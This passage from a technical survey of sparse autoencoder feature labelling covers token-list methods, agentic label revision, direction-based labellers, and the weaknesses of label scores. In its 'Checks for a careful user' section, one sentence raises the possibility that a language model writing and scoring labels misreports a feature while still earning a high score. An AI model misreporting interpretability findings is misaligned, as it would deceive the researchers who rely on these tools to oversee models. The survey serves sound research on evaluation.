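The input side of a feature can also be read without any texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a feature's encoder weights *w<sub>i</sub>* with the vector *e<sub>t</sub>* by which the language model represents each input token *t*. The product

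$$r_{i,t} = w_i \cdot e_t$$

is high for tokens that tend to switch the feature on. The output list comes from the decoder direction, as in VocabProj. The result is two lists of tokens and no sentence. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the output list contains "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". For another it is "your" in several languages.

Most lists aren't so clear. Liu and Deng count a list as meaningful if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling, if the model represents them as similar, and if a few tokens stand out from the rest. On the output side, an average of 24% of features per layer pass in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. Liu and Deng also show that about half of the features pass with looser thresholds, and about a tenth with stricter ones. The spelling criterion makes a feature less likely to pass if it promotes a theme through words that look nothing alike.

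The pattern across layers is less sensitive to the choice of thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses different vectors for reading and writing tokens, the input lists are clear in the early layers and nearly useless after the first third of the model. The share of features whose output lists pass rises from near zero at the start of the model to more than half in the last layer. A labelling system could use this pattern to choose which list to consult at each layer.

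To check that the output lists describe real effects, Liu and Deng deleted features while the model read a text on which those features fired. They measured how much each deletion changed the logit of the token at the top of the feature's list, and compared this with the change from deleting another feature of similar size. The feature whose list supplied the token had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This test is fairly easy to pass, because there was no particular reason to expect the other feature to affect that token. Still, it confirms that later layers don't usually cancel the effect that the weights predict.

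Some features have effects that neither list shows. To draw on earlier tokens, a model computes a query at each position and a key at each earlier position, and attends most where the two match. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the weights that produce queries and keys in the next layer, and found features that strongly affect this matching. Deleting one of them changed the attention pattern far more than deleting a feature of similar size did. Such a feature may have no theme, but an explainer that has to describe its example texts will still give it one.

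### Agents that test and revise their labels

All of these methods write a label once. A person would guess a label, try a few sentences in the test box and change the guess if it failed. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 do a simple version of this. It proposed counterexamples and revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded, which raised the scores. A later system for image models, MAIA, could generate and edit pictures to test its ideas. Atkinson and Feucht report that judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

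*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) applies the idea to SAE features, and later researchers cite it as evidence that one-step labels are too broad and simple. The most detailed results are for neurons. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, except for a clustering step, which uses text embeddings.

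1. A first agent reads the strongest examples and writes down every plausible pattern.
2. A second agent splits this draft into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol # in a comment".
3. The third step groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group, so that a neuron with several meanings can have several labels.
4. A last agent rewrites each label. It proposes eight versions, a simulator predicts the neuron's activations from each, and the agent sees the scores before it tries again, for up to five rounds.

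Rewriting the labels raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in tests on 200 frequently firing neurons in each of four layers of three models. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. The baseline was the same system without this last step, so the gain measures the value of revision, not the advantage over an ordinary label. Liu and colleagues describe only one held-out set of texts, which they used both to choose among versions and to score them. If there was no other set, some of the gain comes from choosing, out of up to 40 versions, one that scored well partly by chance.

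The steps can lose information as well as add it. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, the first draft for a Llama neuron begins with calculation and computing, but none of the six final labels mentions either. Another neuron's three labels are the town name "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world. These labels describe one idea at three levels of generality, so the average of about five meanings per Llama neuron probably includes some double counting.

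Agents also take a lot of compute. With up to 40 versions for each meaning and about five meanings, a single Llama neuron may need 200 labels, each with its own round of predictions. The usual pipeline writes one label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out exhaustive use, but they don't report how much compute it takes. An SAE feature should have fewer meanings than a neuron, but even with one meaning each, 34 million features could require 1.4 billion labels. For now, using agents makes sense only for features that someone has already decided to examine.

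### A label from the direction alone

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead try to minimize the work needed to label each feature. They insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and train the model to describe what the direction means. Once trained, the model can label a feature without example texts or token lists.

The prompt is the same for every feature. It tells the model to expect an intervention in its hidden states and ends with "The target concept is:", which the model has to complete. At one chosen layer, the method changes the activations *h<sub>s</sub>* of the last four tokens of the formatted prompt:

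$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here *n̄* is the average length of the four activations, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2. At that setting, the added vector is one fifth as long as the average activation, whatever the direction. For example, an activation of (30, 40) has length 50. If the average length is also 50 and the direction is (0.8, 0.6), the one for Korean text in the invented dictionary, the method adds 0.2 × 50 × (0.8, 0.6) = (8, 6), which gives (38, 46). The remaining layers then process the changed activations and produce the label.

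This hardly works without training. Before Meng and colleagues fine-tuned it, the best model matched the existing label for only 1% to 3% of features. After fine-tuning on just 1,500 examples, it matched 36% to 74%, depending on the test set. They adjusted only the parts of the model after the chosen layer, so that the direction would keep its original meaning at the point where it enters the model.

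The training data consists of features paired with their Neuronpedia labels, up to 48,000 pairs per dictionary. Many Neuronpedia labels aren't good enough to learn from. When Meng and colleagues read 200 random features from a dictionary for Gemma 3 27B, they found no coherent pattern in the top examples of 155. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label, or 11.5% of the sample. The team therefore used a language model to filter the pairs, keeping only those with consistent examples and a specific label that fitted at least seven in every eight examples.

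After training on 12,000 pairs, the model labeled 1,000 features that it had not seen in training, sampled from the whole dictionary. The table gives the share of these labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's.

| Model | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Two-thirds | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 29% | 22% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 39% | 40% | 25% |

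With 48,000 pairs, the best setting (the 27B model at layer 16) reached 52%, and 56% on another 1,000 features that passed a stricter filter. It reached 81% on 200 features from the start of the dictionary, where the SAE's training method concentrates the features most useful for reconstruction. Late layers are probably harder because the model has fewer layers left in which to turn the direction into words. Token lists, by contrast, are clearest near the final layer, so each method could be used where the other is weak.

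The trained model also works on dictionaries that it wasn't trained on. Its labels agreed with 64% of those for a smaller dictionary of the same layer, on the test set built to the looser standard. For features of other models, Meng and colleagues trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Using this map, the 27B model labelled the 1B model's features about as well as the 1B model's own labeller, which was weak, and labelled the 4B model's features somewhat worse than the 4B model's own labeller.

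Training the largest version took about two hours on four graphics processors. After that, labeling a feature takes one short prompt and an answer of at most 15 tokens, compared with 1,280 tokens of excerpts in the usual pipeline. The main drawback is that the filtered training labels depend on the older method and carry over its mistakes.

The agreement rates measure how often a new label matches a reference label, not how often either is true. Both labels come from language models, and the reference label is based on example texts. The judge, also a language model, accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the reference, or only strongly associated with it. Sometimes the new label is better. For a feature that fires on the word "forever" in all kinds of sentences, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new method's is "forever". The new method also identifies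 a feature for "guess what", which Neuronpedia describes as guessing or asking questions.

Meng and colleagues also tried inputs that no example text could provide. Inserting the directions for coffee and love together produced "love of coffee". Reversing the direction for "lessons learned" produced "lesson plan", which is related but not the opposite. These results suggest that the model uses the direction itself, but they are selected examples, not a systematic test.

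More seriously, every test feature had passed the same kind of filter as the training examples. The rates therefore apply to features with a clear pattern and a good existing label, about one in nine of the features in the random sample. The model will also label the rest, and a fluent label for a feature with no coherent pattern looks just like a correct one.

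## How are labels tested, and can the scores be trusted?

A wrong label can sound as plausible as a correct one, so researchers test whether each label predicts which texts make the feature fire. A scorer, usually another language model, makes these predictions from the label alone. Researchers compare dictionaries and labelling methods by their average scores, and some also use individual scores to decide which features to keep. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors of AI-written text that give readable reasons for each decision. The filtered versions use only features whose labels scored above 0.7. The reasons are only as reliable as those scores, and recent studies have found problems with almost every step of the testing.

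### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI, the research group behind *delphi*, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every firing, but low precision because it also fits a lot of text where the feature doesn't fire. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. It has high precision but misses the firings after "won't".

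A test that measures only precision or only recall can't identify the right label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

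Overlap is the number of pictures where the label applies and the neuron fires, divided by the number where either or both are true. Overlap is the only measure that gives "pet" a higher score than every other label. Researchers often ask people whether a label fits a neuron's strongest examples, but this measures only recall, so "animal" would score as well as "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested whether each of 18 measures fell when they made a correct label too narrow, by deleting half of its matches at random, or too broad. Only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The popular measures that failed included AUC, which is the probability that a random text on which the neuron fires gets a higher rating than a random text on which it does not. They also included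 correlation computed on a sample that mixes a neuron's strongest texts with random ones, which Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2.

### How the six scores work

Simulation, the score from that GPT-2 work, is the correlation between the strength *â<sub>t</sub>* that the scorer predicts for each token *t* from the label and the real strength *a<sub>t</sub>*, over all tokens of all test texts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

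The bars mark averages. Suppose a feature fires only on the last of four tokens, with strength 4, and the scorer predicts a strength of 2 on each of the last two tokens and 0 on the others. Then *r* is 4 / (√12 × √4), or about 0.58. Doubling all the predictions would not change *r*, so they don't have to match the feature's scale.

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact strengths is less important than predicting whether the feature fires at all, since an SAE feature is silent on nearly all text. They introduced five other scores, two of which are simple yes-or-no tests. In detection, the scorer reads an excerpt and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the excerpt has marks around some tokens, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The usual summary of such answers is balanced accuracy:

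$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(T + (1 - F)\bigr)$$

*T* is the share of firing examples that the scorer marks "yes", and *F* is the share of silent examples that it wrongly marks "yes". Guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 firing and 100 silent examples, taking ten firing examples from each of ten bands of strength.

Surprisal and embedding give each text a rating instead of a yes or no. For surprisal, a language model measures how much more probable a text *x* becomes when it follows the label *z* instead of the placeholder *z*<sub>0</sub>, "Various unrelated sentences":

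$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

For embedding, a small model turns the label and each text into vectors, and each text's rating is the cosine similarity between its vector and the label's. The final score in both cases is the AUC.

The intervention score tests a label for what the feature does to the output. The model continues each prompt twice, once normally and once while the researchers steer it with the feature. The scorer reads each continuation and estimates how likely the label is to be the right description of what the passage contains more of:

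$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\log p(z \mid y_{\mathrm{steered}}) - \log p(z \mid y_{\mathrm{normal}})\bigr]$$

Here 𝔼<sub>*x*</sub> is the average over prompts, and *y* is a continuation. If steering raised the label's probability from 1% to 5% on every prompt, *S* would be ln 5, or 1.6. Strong steering makes any feature look meaningful, so Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal strength. They measure strength by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities:

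$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{normal}} \,\Vert\, p_{\mathrm{steered}})\bigr]$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained SAE scored higher than random directions and higher than the same features with their labels shuffled.

### What the scores cost and how well they match human ratings

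The prices below are for testing 100,000 labels on 100 examples each. All the scoring methods except embedding use Llama 3.1 70B. The last column gives each score's rank correlation with human ratings.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 labels | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 or $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not reported | 0.34 |
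| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Intervention | not reported | not compared |

Simulation costs $3,600 if the scorer can predict all tokens in one pass. That requires access to the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which the providers of the best closed models didn't offer. Without that access, the scorer has to predict one token at a time, which costs $18,700. For the 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, fuzzing would cost about $230,000, one-pass simulation about $1.2 million, and token-by-token simulation about $6.4 million. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer would cost roughly nine to twelve times as much.

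Human raters judged, on a scale from 1 to 4, how well a label described the feature's activity in a given text. They covered 81 labels and 700 texts. With so few labels, the 95% confidence interval around 0.69 runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.79, so the order of the top three scores could be due to chance. The gap between those three and the last two is more convincing. The wording of the scale suggests that raters saw only texts on which the feature fires. If so, their ratings are also weak evidence about precision.

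A label's scores often differ between tests, and the difference can help explain what is wrong with the label. One label from Paulo and colleagues describes verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. It gets 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because it identifies the right kind of word but not the sentences in which the feature fires. A label about web addresses with query parameters gets 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer can recognise a marked web address but can't identify which part of it makes the feature fire.

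### Why a 95% label can be wrong almost every time

Half of the examples in these tests make the feature fire, but in ordinary text an SAE feature typically fires in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, according to Paulo and colleagues.

Suppose a feature fires in exactly one of 10,000 contexts. Its label leads the scorer to say yes to 95% of firing contexts and 5% of silent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. That is far above the typical label, which scores about 0.76 on fuzzing. Now apply the label to a million contexts:

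1. The feature fires in 100 of them, and the scorer picks out 95.
2. The feature is silent in the other 999,900, and the scorer picks out 49,995 of these by mistake.
3. Of the 50,090 contexts picked out, 95 are real, which is about 0.2%.

In general, if a feature fires in a share *p* of contexts, the precision of its label is

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

The next table keeps *T* at 95% and varies the false positives.

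| False positives | Balanced accuracy | Share of picked contexts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.00% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 97.00% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 97.45% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 97.50% | 49% |

The last three labels have almost the same balanced accuracy, though the last is about 50 times as precise as the one with 1% false positives. A test with 100 silent examples can't reliably separate them either, because a label with a 1% false positive rate would produce no false positives in more than a third of such tests.

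This problem is worst for someone who uses a label to predict where a feature will fire, such as a researcher who reads "deception" and assumes the feature fires on deception and little else. It is less serious for someone who starts from a text where the feature has already fired, though the label can still mislead them about why it fired.

Random silent examples are also too easy. They hardly ever contain the word "stop", so the overly broad label for EleutherAI's feature would pass. A better test uses hard negatives, which are silent texts that resemble those that make the feature fire. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them through features with similar decoder directions, and cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish a feature from such neighbours. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) includes a related test for "descriptive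 collision", where one label also fits unrelated features.

### High scores for labels that miss what a neuron does

Researchers could judge the scores more easily if they had correct labels for comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks other SAE measures on artificial models with known features, but this method doesn't work for label scores because they require real text. Researchers have therefore had to look for indirect signs of failure.

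In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the best of the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. OpenAI had said that labels with such scores account, according to GPT-4, for most of what strongly activates their neurons. For each label, a language model wrote sentences containing words that the label covers, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected texts on which the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered them.

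Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled as responding to colours, fired on "violet" but not "magenta".

These labels could score well in simulation because each test set had only ten texts, five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label wrongly includes 2001, but the test reveals this error only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

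Some labels are hard to test because their wording is vague. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and whether food "related to" pizza means its ingredients or all Italian food. Two scorers could reasonably read such a label differently, so the score depends partly on the scorer's interpretation.

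Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels describe the neurons' effects on the model's output, by swapping activations between prompts. For a neuron labeled as representing years, they would record its activation on "The year after 2000 is", then run "The year after 2023 is" with that activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

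They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, changing anywhere from 1% to 100% of a layer's neurons at once. Choosing the neurons by their labels worked no better than choosing them at random, except on numbers. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant words worked much better than either method. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer contained neurons that affected these tasks, but the labels were little help in finding them.

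The results are for neurons, and the researchers never found a task where changing a single neuron was enough. This could be as much because neurons are a poor unit of analysis as because the labels are poor. SAE features often have clearer effects, but detection, fuzzing and simulation scores don't measure them, so Paulo and colleagues added the intervention score.

### Random networks also get good labels

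A label can be accurate without describing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

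For the largest model, the label scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in smaller models, which may be why Bricken and colleagues could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one by its label scores. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated, and scores fell to near chance.

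Some features from a random network may be easy to label because the network still processes each token consistently, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on one word wherever it appears. One feature in a randomised model fires on the word "small" in all three of its top examples. The explainer labelled it as adjectives describing size, or nouns "described in terms of their size". A reader of that label would think the network had a concept of size, but its weights were random and the feature may respond only to the word "small".

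To measure this difference, the researchers calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If *q<sub>t</sub>* is the share of a feature's total strength that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$$

A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its strength equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while in the random models it stayed lower. Only the trained models had many features that fired on varied tokens and still had high-scoring labels. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that an average label score can't show whether SAEs find anything real in trained models.

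Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from a random start. These SAEs reached an automated interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for unrestricted SAEs.

This result is a little less damaging than it sounds, because both versions of the SAE could still learn something. In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with some direction at right angles to the start, far more than two random directions would have in a space of 2,304 dimensions. In the version with a fixed decoder, the encoder could still learn when each feature should fire. An SAE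 with no training, which Paulo and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 9B, scored only 0.55 on fuzzing, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE with the same number of features. Label scores can therefore detect a completely random dictionary, but not one that has learned to fire at sensible times while its directions stay mostly random.

### Scores change when researchers repeat the test

For a score to be useful, a feature that scores well once should score well again. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of example texts, the explainer, or the wording of the label. They also compared three SAE designs.

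Their main measure is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between features, rather than from changes in each feature's own score from test to test. A value of 1 means every feature gets the same score on every test, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
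|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection is the steadiest score overall. It changes little when a different model writes the labels or the labels are reworded, but a new random draw of texts changes its ranking of the features almost completely. Fuzzing is slightly steadier than the other scores across draws, but it is the only one that changes a lot with the wording of the labels. This sensitivity is a problem because fuzzing also had the highest correlation with human ratings.

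The choice of testing procedure affected the scores more than the SAE design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 50%. Someone who compares two SAE designs using one collection and one draw therefore can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the design.

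Average scores were fairly stable from one draw to the next, but the scores of individual features changed. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. Among 250 features, two random sets of ten share 0.4 features on average. Choosing features by label score is therefore close to choosing at random, unlike ranking them by how much deleting each one changes the output, which needs no label. Filters like the one Dugan and colleagues used may have the same problem. They wrote each label from 10 documents and scored it on 50, so different features might pass the filter in a second draw. However, they used a different score, and nobody seems to have repeated the filtering to check.

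Some of the instability probably comes from having too little data. Each collection contained 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. About half of the Apertus features had fewer than ten firing examples. Some differences between text collections are also expected, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. van der Ben and colleagues used a single scorer and studied one layer of each model, and they don't claim that their results hold for every SAE.

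### Earning a high score without reading the label

In fuzzing, the scorer is supposed to use the label to decide whether the marks are right. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule could do using only the marks. He used 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. The stored tests included the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code.

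The code marks firing and silent examples differently. In a firing example, it marks the tokens where the feature reaches at least 30% of its maximum strength in that example, which gives 1.9 marks on average. A silent example has no active tokens, so the code marks random ones. It marks as many as the average number of active tokens in the firing examples, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, so silent examples get more marks, 3.6 on average. In one test, every silent example had two marks and every firing example had one, so counting the marks was enough to classify all 25 correctly.

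A rule that answers yes whenever an example has a different number of marks from the silent examples reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers, which were given the labels. The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks in the silent examples. Another version works out a cutoff from the unlabelled examples. In a test on 500 further features that Chen registered in advance, it reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the scorers. On only 27 tests for Gemma 2 2B, it was unclear whether this second version beat the scorers.

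Chen found similar shortcuts for simulation. Neuronpedia had cut most of its GPT-2 excerpts so that the strongest firing was on the middle token, the ninth of 17. Always predicting a firing on that token, without using any label, gives a correlation of 0.73 with the real strengths. OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL lists the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly first. A rule that predicts firing throughout those five texts and nowhere else scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 could not have used this shortcut because it never saw the order of the list.

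Chen found little sign that scorers use the number of marks as a shortcut. When he gave silent examples marks in the same pattern as firing ones, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the accuracy of a Llama scorer changed by only 0.001. One of the two scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a firing example if its middle token had no mark. It may have relied on the position of the marks, or those examples may have been harder.

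Labels do affect scores in fairer tests. Chen cut new excerpts from web text at random positions, so that the strongest firing could be anywhere in the excerpt, and compared real labels with shuffled ones. A commercial model called Jev had an average simulation score of 0.331 with real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Paulo and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their fuzzing tests, where real labels scored about 0.76 and random ones 0.51. A real label therefore contains information that the scorer uses, although a score such as 0.838 is a poor measure of how much.

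Chen also doesn't show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. Jev's scores on the old and new excerpts agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across 49 features. Removing the marking shortcut also left one published difference between two dictionaries almost unchanged. This is only weak reassurance, because Chen's test for distorted rankings wasn't sensitive. When he planted a position shortcut in the data for half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 attempts.

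### Checks for a careful user

All of these tests depend on the language models being honest. A model that both wrote and scored labels could misreport a feature and still give its label a high score. Other mistakes are easier to catch, with checks that take little effort when applied to a few important features.

1. Score a shuffled label and a simple rule on the same examples. The real label should beat both. The rule should use only things like the number of marks or the position of the middle token. Cutting excerpts at random positions and giving silent examples the same pattern of marks as firing ones removes the most obvious shortcuts.

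2. Repeat the test with new random draws of texts. Van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the top features in two draws overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance. They also ask researchers to report the text collection, the way they chose examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

3. Test precision on text that fits the label. A language model can write 20 varied sentences that the label covers, and the SAE will show whether the feature fires on them. Some silent examples should be near misses, such as "please stop" for the feature that needs "don't" or "won't".

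4. Estimate the false positives in ordinary text. At the price for detection, running one label over 10,000 random excerpts would cost about $0.60. That is cheap for ten features but would come to about $20 million for a dictionary of 34 million. For a feature as rare as one in 10,000, even this sample would contain only about one real firing, so it can reveal a label that is far too broad but can't confirm a precise one.

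5. Look for a simpler explanation. If nearly all of a feature's strength falls on one word, that word is a safer label than the concept behind it. For claims about a whole dictionary, the same scores for an SAE trained on a randomised model show how much of the result needs no learning by the model.

6. Steer or ablate the feature before saying that it causes anything, and compare the result with that of another feature at the same strength.

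## Can the features be grouped into something readable?

Labels would be more useful if a person could read them in groups. Many features in a large dictionary are closely related, so someone who understands one group could skip most of its members. Some researchers look for groups in a finished dictionary, while others train dictionaries that separate broad features from narrow ones. Both approaches reduce how much a person has to read, but many concepts belong to several groups and some don't fit into a hierarchy at all.

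### How one feature becomes many

Feature splitting is easiest to see by comparing dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained several dictionaries on a small model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, Lily and Sue each had their own feature, and the general feature no longer fired on those names.

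*A is for Absorption* calls the second effect feature absorption. It is worse for a reader than plain splitting, because the label "female words" still looks right and the dashboard shows only texts where the feature fires, so the names it misses don't appear.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the model represents "Lily" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, *p* for female words and *c* for this particular name. A dictionary can rebuild *p* + *c* exactly with two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2. It can also use a single Lily feature that points halfway between *p* and *c*, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The single feature incurs a smaller penalty, so training pushes the dictionary towards it, and the female feature does not activate on "Lily".

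He et al. collected a larger family from Llama 3.1 8B, starting from a feature for historical events that harmed humanity. They took the 12 features closest to it from two dictionaries of 32,000 features and 24 more from a dictionary of 128,000. GPT-4o labelled all 36 from their strongest examples. Nearly all the labels are about wars, pandemics, disasters and other crises, ranging from "Wars" to "Vietnam War" and "Names of hurricanes". Five are about the coronavirus and four about the Second World War, partly because the family mixes three dictionaries.

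One feature in the larger dictionary fires only on Brexit. Its closest match in the smaller dictionaries is a general feature for historical movements. He et al. count the Brexit feature as new, but it could also count as a fragment of the general feature.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, test whether a feature from a larger dictionary carries new information by adding it to a smaller one. The reconstruction error falls if the information is new, and rises if the smaller dictionary already had it and now counts it twice. They compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features and found that features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one, including one for "make sure". A small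 dictionary therefore doesn't cover everything in a large one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also found that some broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew and then returned at larger sizes.

### Grouping a finished dictionary

The cheapest method compares decoder directions, as the dashboard's list of similar features does. It needs a threshold for how close two features must be. He and colleagues derive one from random directions. Among *F* random directions in *D* dimensions, it is very unlikely that any pair has a cosine similarity above

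$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{12 \ln F}{D}}$$

For the 128,000-feature Llama dictionary, *D* is 4,096 and ε is 0.186. In a simulation, the most similar random pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, while the least similar pair in the family of 36 had 0.28. So the family isn't a coincidence, though He and colleagues warn that cosine similarity doesn't directly measure similarity of meaning. It is a better guide at high values. For pairs above 0.5 in the GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity accounts for 87% of the variation in how similarly two features fire.

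A two-dimensional map makes these neighbourhoods easier to browse. He et al. made one with UMAP, a method designed to keep close neighbours together. Features about large wars appeared in one corner of the map, and those about climate change, pandemics and financial crises appeared elsewhere. Two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between directions made up of 4,096 numbers, so the distances between clusters are less informative than the clusters themselves.

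Another method groups features that fire together. If *p* is a broad feature and *c* a narrow one, *p* should be active whenever *c* is. Researchers measure this as coverage:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\text{tokens where both fire}}{\text{tokens where } c \text{ fires}}$$

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, show that high coverage is not enough to make one feature the parent of another. One feature in their GPT-2 dictionary fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it had perfect coverage of most of the narrower features that did have a clear meaning. Another fired on words such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Grouping by coverage correctly made two more specific time features its children, but also included a feature that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature fired only weakly on those political words, but coverage counts weak firings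 the same as strong ones.

They therefore add a second condition. A simple classifier learns to separate the tokens where the child fires from all others, which gives an estimate *d*\* of the direction of the child's concept. Both decoder directions must point that way:

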